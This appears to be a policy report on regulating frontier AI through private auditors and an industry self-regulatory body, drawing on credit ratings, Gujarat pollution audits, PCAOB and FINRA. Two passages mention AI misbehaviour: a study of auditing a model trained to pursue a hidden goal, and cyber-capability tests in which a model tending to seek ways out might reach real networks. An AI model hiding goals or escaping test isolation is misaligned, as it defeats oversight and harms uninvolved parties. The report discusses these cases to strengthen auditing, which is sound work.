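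Hadfield expects competition among private regulators to attract investment in better ways of testing AI. She accepts that these regulators will want to please their customers, but one that loses its licence loses its whole market. She therefore thinks they are probably no more likely than a public agency to be captured, that is, to start favouring those they oversee.

Her argument depends on the government being able to see when a private regulator has failed. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but with bioweapons, a strict regulator and a lenient one would have identical records until the first attack. To tell them apart, the government would have to examine developers' models itself, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

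*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits. Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost and technical standards because nobody yet knows which approach works best. He also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than single models, because models change too often to be a stable target for regulation.

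Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do all the work at first. Once an official such as the Commerce Secretary certified that one area of risk had enough accredited auditors, that area would move to a second phase, in which the government and an auditor chosen by the developer would both examine the company. In a third phase, two private auditors would examine the company instead, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

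The government would still carry out some of the examinations in every area and phase, to keep its staff's skills current and to compare its results with the auditors'. A marked difference between two examiners' results would trigger a review. If no good market for audits developed, the first phase would continue, which is an important advantage because there are so few qualified auditors now.

ARI would also rotate auditors and cap the share of income an auditor could take from one developer. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries usually treat 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay within 15 per cent, and there may not be that many. In that case, the firm would need other work, such as testing for companies that use AI, or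 the regulator would have to set a higher cap.

The last design separates auditors from developers most completely. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in and decide who audits whom. The Federation prefers private auditors to direct government oversight partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a president who controlled it could send a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. Choosing among qualified auditors by public lottery would make that harder.

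### What credit ratings show about choice and competition

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bonds backed by mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

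Besides the problem of how they were paid, the agencies relied on models that drew on years when house prices had not fallen nationwide, so they badly underestimated how many borrowers could default together. An honest analyst using the same model would have made much the same mistake. AI auditors could share this weakness if they all used the same popular tests.

Competition did not fix credit ratings and may have made them worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied company bonds as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This is a serious warning for regulatory markets, although the government could withdraw the licences of Hadfield's private regulators if they missed a required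 outcome, and the rating agencies faced little supervision of that kind.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to complex bonds, much as the clearinghouse would assign AI auditors. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea but never adopted it. Issuers still choose and pay most rating agencies.

### The Gujarat experiment

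The best evidence on fixing such conflicts of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to hire private environmental auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state pollution board.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

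Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Plants could no longer reward a lenient auditor or hire one whose fee was too low to cover the tests. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

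Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than from the kind of auditor who took part.

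The plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the board could order them to close. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less than the full effect. ARI's third phase comes close to the whole package. It includes pooled fees, one auditor assigned by the government, and continuing government examinations, but the developer would still choose the other auditor.

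### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably carries over well, since an AI auditor who hopes for another contract has the same reason to soften a finding as an auditor in Gujarat. Repeating the work could even be easier, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model with its settings, and the agency can rerun the auditor's test on that copy. Smoke changes from day to day, so an engineer who returns a week later may get a different reading even if the first was accurate.

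Other features of the experiment are harder to reproduce. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random. If only two firms in the country can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, choosing between them at random changes little. A developer may also reasonably object to giving an unfamiliar auditor access to its secrets. The agency could let the developer reject an auditor only if it states a conflict of interest.

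The biggest difference between auditing pollution in Gujarat and auditing AI is what auditors get wrong. In Gujarat, auditors could measure smoke with a standard instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. They mostly knew how to do this but reported false numbers. An AI auditor may miss a dangerous ability because its tests aren't good enough, and honestly report that it found none. Changing who pays auditors removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't make them better at testing. The payment reforms should therefore help most with simple factual claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test, and least with claims that a model is safe.

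### Inspecting the auditors

The United States changed how it oversees company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and required lead audit partners to rotate off a client after five years.

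The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The board registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

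Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the American system leaves the main conflict of interest in place and relies on inspection to limit the damage. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) suggests that inspection helps. He compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits Gujarat's experience with repeated measurements.

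Inspections have not made poor work rare. Inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits the board reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures are higher than the general rate because the board looks for risky audits to review. A badly supported opinion can also still be correct. But the findings show that a firm can do careless work even after holding a licence for two decades.

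Auditors can also try to cheat the inspections. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review, which let its partners improve the files in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In a field as small as AI evaluation, people will often move between the agency and the auditors, so the agency should restrict who knows which audits it will check.

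Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI auditors, and ARI proposes a government regulator to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit with government-approved standards, partly because it could pay staff more than a government agency could. Either body would have an advantage over the PCAOB if it could run its own tests on the model. An inspector who only reads an auditor's files will see whether the auditor followed its method, but may not notice that the method was too weak.

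### Why two auditors may not be twice as good

Using two auditors should reduce the number of faults missed. Suppose each auditor misses a serious fault 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), or 40 faults out of 1,000.

But if both auditors use the same tests and have the same blind spots, they miss the same faults. Up to 20 per cent of faults, or 200, then get through, and the second audit adds nothing. Real auditors would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose no available test can detect 10 per cent of faults, and each auditor independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each auditor still misses 20 per cent overall, but only about 11 per cent get past both.

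This matters for ARI's plan, which treats disagreement between examiners as a warning sign. Two auditors with the same blind spot will agree, and that will look reassuring. This risk is lower in the second phase than in the third, because government examiners can use classified tests that a private firm doesn't have. In the third phase, the government could assign the auditor whose methods differ most from those of the auditor the developer chose.

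An agency can also measure how much auditors' mistakes overlap by planting faults and seeing who finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed, which supports Brundage and colleagues' case for deeper access. One model is a very small test, but an agency would learn more about an auditor from regular exercises of this kind than from the auditor's application form.

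### What California and Illinois provide

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a process for recognising auditors but does not require anyone to use them. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

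The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation because of failings including conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

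An IVO can take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but a company unhappy with an honest report can still hire a different IVO the next year, which is the problem Gujarat had. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require the agency to repeat any of the IVOs' audits.

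The legislature considered a stronger draft in 2026. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with state law and one for safety practices well above that minimum. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the standards. An auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 therefore still has no public standard for judging whether a safety framework is adequate.

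The companion law, AB 1405, became Chapter 178 of the state's 2026 statutes on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that the law requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors and imposes registration duties on anyone who offers or conducts AI audits. Registration identifies who is in the business, unlike designation under SB 813, which recognises expertise.

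Even a registry costs money. The agency estimated that the auditor programme in a July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure matches CAISI's whole budget. The signed version of the bill may cost a different amount.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either California law by requiring developers to undergo audits. This guarantees work for auditors and stops the least careful developers from opting out, but the audits may still be poor, as the court-ordered ones in Gujarat showed. A company that has to buy an audit it doesn't want will look for a cheap and easy one unless someone else chooses the auditor or checks the result.

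### Should passing an audit protect a developer in court?

Ball would protect certified developers from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when users misuse their models. People could still bring civil rights and consumer protection claims. The main argument for this protection is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and it could persuade them to accept stricter checks than Congress is ready to impose. Another argument is that a developer can't control everything that millions of users do with its model.

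The protection leaves victims to bear the losses. If a criminal with no money uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital can't sue the developer, even if the private body overlooked an obvious weakness. The protection also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. A developer that expects $50 million in misuse claims would gladly pay $5 million for a certificate and would choose the body most likely to grant one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they would have to overcome a stronger incentive than the one that distorted credit ratings.

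California legislators drafted and later dropped provisions that would have given developers legal protection if their models were certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill at first gave these developers an affirmative defence, which would have defeated claims for injury or property damage. A later draft instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity.

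Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can present a thorough audit as evidence, and a victim can challenge a weak one, for example by showing that the auditor spent only three days on it. This keeps some reward for good audits without letting any certificate guarantee protection from liability, though the reward may be too small to attract a reluctant developer. ARI would likewise give developers no protection for passing an examination.

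Auditors are much smaller than developers, and a developer could sue an auditor whose honest report lowered the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most. They propose a safe harbour, a limited legal protection, for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm.

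ARI would give auditors some protection from lawsuits while the government examines the same area, and reduce it once the public relies mainly on private examinations. It would probably be better to treat lawsuits by developers differently from lawsuits by injured people from the start. Auditors need protection from developers that dislike an accurate finding, but they have a much weaker claim to protection from people harmed by their negligence.

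### Who answers when a test does harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause damage, as incidents at an outside evaluator showed in 2026. To measure how well a model can attack computers, an auditor has to let it attack something, often with the safeguards off. If the auditor doesn't properly isolate the test network, the model may reach real companies that never agreed to take part.

Several parties could then share the blame. The developer supplied a model without its usual safeguards, the auditor built the faulty network, and the agency may have required the test. The developer may also have known from its own trials that the model tended to look for ways out, and failed to mention it. Victims would struggle to recover money from a federal agency because American law shields many government policy decisions from damages claims.

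One fair rule would let victims claim from either the developer or the auditor, and leave those two to divide the cost under their contract, so that victims wouldn't have to work out who had misconfigured what. Auditors would need insurance, and developers might have to cover losses above a set amount, since one bad incident could bankrupt a small nonprofit auditor. The auditor should still bear part of the loss to give it a reason to be careful.

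A safe harbour should not remove this responsibility. Brundage and colleagues propose one that would protect good-faith testing only if the auditor did nothing illegal on other grounds, so it would often not cover a break-in at an outside company. An agency could reduce the danger earlier by making safe test facilities a condition of accreditation. It could inspect the network before the auditor receives a model without safeguards, and require that the test be watched by someone with the authority to stop it.

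## An industry body supervised by the agency

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would write rules for every frontier developer and check that they comply. Industry representatives would sit on its board, and a government agency would supervise it. An accredited auditor, by contrast, checks only the developers that hire it or that an agency assigns to it. In the summer of 2026, officials and AI companies seriously considered an SRO for the United States, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

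### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer trade securities for the public. FINRA gets most of its income from the industry, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money.

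Suppose FINRA's staff notice that brokers are selling risky investments to retired people who don't understand them. The staff draft a rule that makes brokers record why each investment suits the customer. If FINRA's board approves the draft, the SEC publishes it, takes public comments and decides whether it can take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules without FINRA's consent.

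FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and more often if the firm looks risky. If they find that a firm kept no such records, FINRA can fine the firm and suspend or bar the brokers responsible. Most firms settle, but a firm that contests the case goes before a panel that usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can then appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

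FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

### FINRA's record

Critics mostly accuse FINRA of leniency. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it didn't label any in the first year. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it isn't disinterested, since it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits.

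*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, gives more systematic evidence. It found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA was evidently letting many repeat offenders keep working, but the economists could find this out only because FINRA makes brokers' records public.

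A private regulator can also miss fraud because it interprets its authority too narrowly. After the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud collapsed in 2009, a committee appointed by FINRA's board found that at least five sources had warned FINRA's predecessor about his certificates of deposit. Staff had doubted whether the certificates counted as securities, and so whether they had authority to act. The case is poor evidence that a direct regulator would have done better, because the SEC's inspector general found that its Fort Worth office had suspected a fraud since 1997 without stopping it.

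The SEC has also supervised FINRA unevenly. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's examinations and enforcement and had largely neglected its governance and executive pay. The SEC later began inspecting those areas.

### How electricity and nuclear power do it differently

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its standards were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Official investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards, and in 2005 Congress made such standards compulsory.

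NERC's board has no industry seats, but power companies and other interested parties vote on proposed standards, which normally need a two-thirds majority. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular problem, but unlike the SEC, it can't write the standard itself.

This can make the system slow. After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze shut down plants across Texas. Millions of people lost power and more than 200 died. A compulsory standard on winter preparation took effect only in 2023. FERC shares the blame, since it could have ordered NERC to write one in the ten years between the two freezes.

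The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which doesn't supervise it. The nuclear industry founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant and then rates it. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The NRC keeps its own inspectors and rules, and its power to shut a plant.

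Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the company to fix it. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then put heavy pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that peer pressure achieved a great deal but depended on the threat of NRC action.

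In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, to supplement government regulation, not replace it. The commission saw a difficulty in that oil companies competed on technology, whereas nuclear operators had few technical secrets to keep from each other. AI developers also compete on technology, so an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks reviewing Anthropic's safeguards would probably learn things that helped OpenAI build better models. An AI institute would therefore need its own permanent reviewers, who would lack some of the current knowledge that makes peer review useful.

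### The proposals for AI

Thomas proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google would start with audits of procedure. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed it. Before each major release, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Once the FARO had technical standards, auditors could test the models against them. Auditors would see only a predefined set of documents, and their reports would stay confidential.

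Google's list of precedents is too broad. It includes the American Medical Association, which lobbies for doctors and which they don't have to join. A body with those features would be a trade association rather than a regulator.

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body centred on testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before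 the end of the year.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan for a new regulator. According to the version in Claims Journal, the regulator would report to the SEC, and the finance and AI industries would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI cyberattacks, and developers wanted more predictable treatment after the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The report did not specify how the regulator would be funded or what it would test.

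Thomas then published a much more detailed design at the end of July.

| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent directors and industry | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not reported | Independent majority of two or three seats; developers elect the rest |
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | Federal government; agency not named | SEC | New agency in Commerce, built from part of CAISI |
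| Who defines "frontier" | NIST or the FARO | The body itself | Not reported | Supervisor |
| Government power over rules | Veto | Not specified | Not reported | Approve, edit, order a rule, or write one if the SRO fails to |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Charge on computing providers |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Mutual recognition with other countries | Same tests as other frontier models | Not reported | Only compliant models, with most duties on US hosts and deployers |

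### Who would run it, and who would supervise it

Hassabis wants Turing Award winners and other leading experts on the board. Thomas thinks judgement and experience of challenging powerful firms matter more, because the staff would write the rules and run the tests. He would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them.

In his design, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. He argues that this would select governors whom developers respect. It would also let developers block a candidate for being too strict, which is a serious drawback. The supervisor could veto a candidate but couldn't appoint someone the industry governors had rejected.

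The choice of supervisor involves a similar trade-off. The SEC knows how to oversee an SRO but doesn't have the expertise or security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. CAISI has more of the right expertise but is part of a standards body that doesn't regulate anyone. Thomas would therefore move CAISI's model testing and coordination between agencies into a separate supervisor within the Commerce Department. He accepts that the department tends to favour industry, but argues that presidents now control every candidate agency anyway.

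The supervisor would have the SEC's power to change rules and FERC's power to order new ones. It could, for example, give the SRO six months to propose a rule on AI agents that work unsupervised for days. If the SRO proposed nothing adequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself. NERC's long delay over winter standards shows why the supervisor needs this power. Thomas would limit the power to topics in the statute and require public comment, written reasons and court review, because a politically motivated supervisor could otherwise take over the rulebook.

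### Paying through a charge on computing

Thomas would charge computing providers a percentage of their sales, set within legal limits, and expects them to pass the cost on to customers. If those sales came to $300 billion a year, a charge of 0.1 per cent would raise $300 million. That would pay 150 engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as a benchmark and leave $150 million for everything else. No single developer could threaten the body's budget, and companies running foreign or open-weight models on American computers would contribute too.

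A charge only on sales of computing could distort competition. Google trains models in its own data centres, while some of its rivals rent much of their computing, so the charge would fall more heavily on those rivals. To prevent this, the law would also have to count computing that a company supplies to itself. The charge would reach customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a university modelling the climate, unless the law exempted them.

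### Foreign and open-weight models

Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them or sit on the board. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified the version they sold. This would cover most business use, although a determined individual could still reach an uncertified model.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to regulate because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would have the supervisor test them at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A company that deployed one would have to attest that it had not trained away the safeguards. This gives honest businesses a clear rule but does little about criminals who download the weights and run them privately, which is when open-weight models are most dangerous.

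Google hopes that other countries will eventually accept the FARO's findings if the United States accepts theirs, which would save developers from repeating tests. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that countries with little say in the American standard could end up adopting it. A model might pass tests in English and fail in a language that its testers never used.

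### What became of the Bessent plan

The administration went further with the idea than the July report suggested. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization before the effort stopped. In mid-August, they briefed President Trump and leading developers on the plan.

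Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump on a call that week that he opposed the plan. The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* cites one person's account that he didn't ask Trump to drop it, only to appoint people who favoured light regulation. A *Wall Street Journal* report from mid-September describes stronger opposition. In the version in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each raised concerns with Trump, who did not agree to set up the body. Musk had called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful" in July.

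On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord instead. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that such voluntary commitments can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The accord created no industry regulator, and the United States still had none for frontier AI in December 2026.

The idea could return. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry establish an SRO, but this is not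 announced policy.

### Would the largest developers control it?

Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk feared that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three men have commercial reasons to oppose it, but people without those reasons share the worry. Bessent himself warned Congress in September against letting the large labs capture their regulator, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organizations can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

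Thomas replies that competition between members will keep the body enforcing its rules, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and at least one will usually want it enforced. This is plausible for a rule on securing model weights, where a company that has already spent the money wants its rivals to spend it too. The argument fails where every member gains from leniency. For example, no developer would benefit much from pressing for a rule that made all of them wait another month before each release.

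An independent majority helps with this only if its members stay independent. Gondwe would add public summaries of audits, limits on people moving between the body and the developers, and a public-interest majority on the board. He also objects to Google's wish for the FARO to balance safety against "speed to market", because a regulator with that duty could find it hard to justify any delay.

Smaller developers could be left without a seat. If five developers elected the industry governors by simple majority, three that cooperated could win every seat. FINRA reserves three of its industry seats for small firms, and an AI body could do something similar. Rules can also burden newcomers unintentionally. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and has about 3,200 now. Small brokerages often blame the decline on the cost of compliance, though cheap online trading also drove many of them out.

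Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups and universities. Thomas argues that a start-up able to train a frontier model can afford to comply. Both points are fair, but they give incumbents a strong interest in how "frontier" is defined. Incumbents could set the threshold low to burden a rising competitor or high to exempt themselves. Hassabis would leave that decision to the industry body. Thomas would give it to the supervisor, which is clearly safer.

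### The constitutional limit on private rulemaking

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

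A recent dispute over horse racing tested how much control the government must keep over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little power over the authority's rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules itself. Appeals courts later disagreed about whether the authority could enforce them, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told those courts to reconsider.

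Enforcement may be the greater legal risk for an AI body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer that had to shelve a model as soon as an AI SRO failed it would have a similar argument. The law could let the supervisor review such a decision within days, before it took effect. The supervisor would then need staff who could judge the test themselves.

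Thomas's design addresses most of these concerns in theory, since the supervisor would approve every rule and could edit it, and developers could appeal. But he argues that an executive order would not be enough, and that Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act and buy AI only from companies that follow its standards.

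The doctrine doesn't settle whether private regulators are desirable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier Examiner article that called SROs opaque private bodies using powers that belong in government, but argues that an SRO may still suit AI because federal rulemaking is so slow.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the body

An agency can make little use of its legal authority to overrule a self-regulatory organization (SRO) if it can't tell when the SRO is wrong. An SRO with 100 engineers at $1 million a year each would spend $100 million a year on them, ten times the whole budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would mostly have to accept the SRO's account of which models were safe.

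Thomas partly addresses this by letting the supervisor enforce the rules directly and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. He expects the SRO to handle examinations and lighter penalties, leaving the supervisor to save its resources for serious cases. This is sensible if the supervisor still does enough testing to notice serious cases the SRO misses. A fixed share of the computing charge could pay for this testing, so that the supervisor's budget would grow with the SRO's.

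### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a FINRA-style body could work but list five problems that its supporters have not solved. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

They list independence first. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings, and warn that even public governors' interests can shift over time. They propose separating the funding so that no AI company pays for writing the standards. Industry would fund shared testing tools, and institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would organise the evaluations.

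This would make the standards much more independent, but it would give up what Thomas considers a main advantage of an SRO, that industry helps write the rules quickly and with inside knowledge. It also wouldn't settle who pays for the standards if Congress won't. Developers could still comment on drafts and lend engineers to build the tools, so the standard-setters would still have some of the industry's knowledge.

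On national security, they point out that an AI body might discover how to attack a power grid, whereas no FINRA examination has ever produced a military secret. The body's access to every developer's unreleased models would also make it a prime target for spies. They propose a small group with security clearances, and separate channels for public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. Google would also seek clearances for the FARO's staff.

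They doubt that allies or the public would trust an industry-funded American body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies care about. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect money for studying harms such as loss of privacy. Thomas would keep foreign companies off the board, but foreign governments could still sit on it without taking part in classified work.

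Testers can only examine what developers show them, and most people able to test AI systems work for developers. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of company funding to several years of access, including access to internal models, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Compulsory membership would secure access more firmly. Nguyen and colleagues would also build careers in evaluation through scholarships that require public service.

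Institutional design can do least about the problem of measurement. Tests are still immature and their results go out of date, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one test of one model, and would describe early results as provisional. This fits Google's plan to start by auditing procedures much better than it fits Hassabis's plan to make models pass a test, because provisional results are a weak basis for banning a product.

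### Coordinator or gatekeeper?

FINRA mostly regulates how firms behave and seldom vets an investment before anyone can sell it. Hassabis's compulsory stage would give an AI body a power that FINRA rarely uses. Thomas goes further and would require even models that a developer uses only internally to pass vetting.

In either design, a compulsory pass would work like a licence, even if it were called self-regulation, because the body, rather than the developer, would make the final decision on release. A small developer whose rivals sit on the board might have less control over its own release than it would under a government agency.

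Developers would keep more control if the body published clear limits, such as a maximum success rate for a specified set of cyberattacks, because they could then check their own models, fix them and predict the result. If the body could fail a model because its experts felt uneasy, every release would depend on their judgement. Testing for dangers such as loss of control is closer to this second case. Appeals would help only if they were quick, since a model may be out of date by the time a case has gone through the board, the supervisor and a court.

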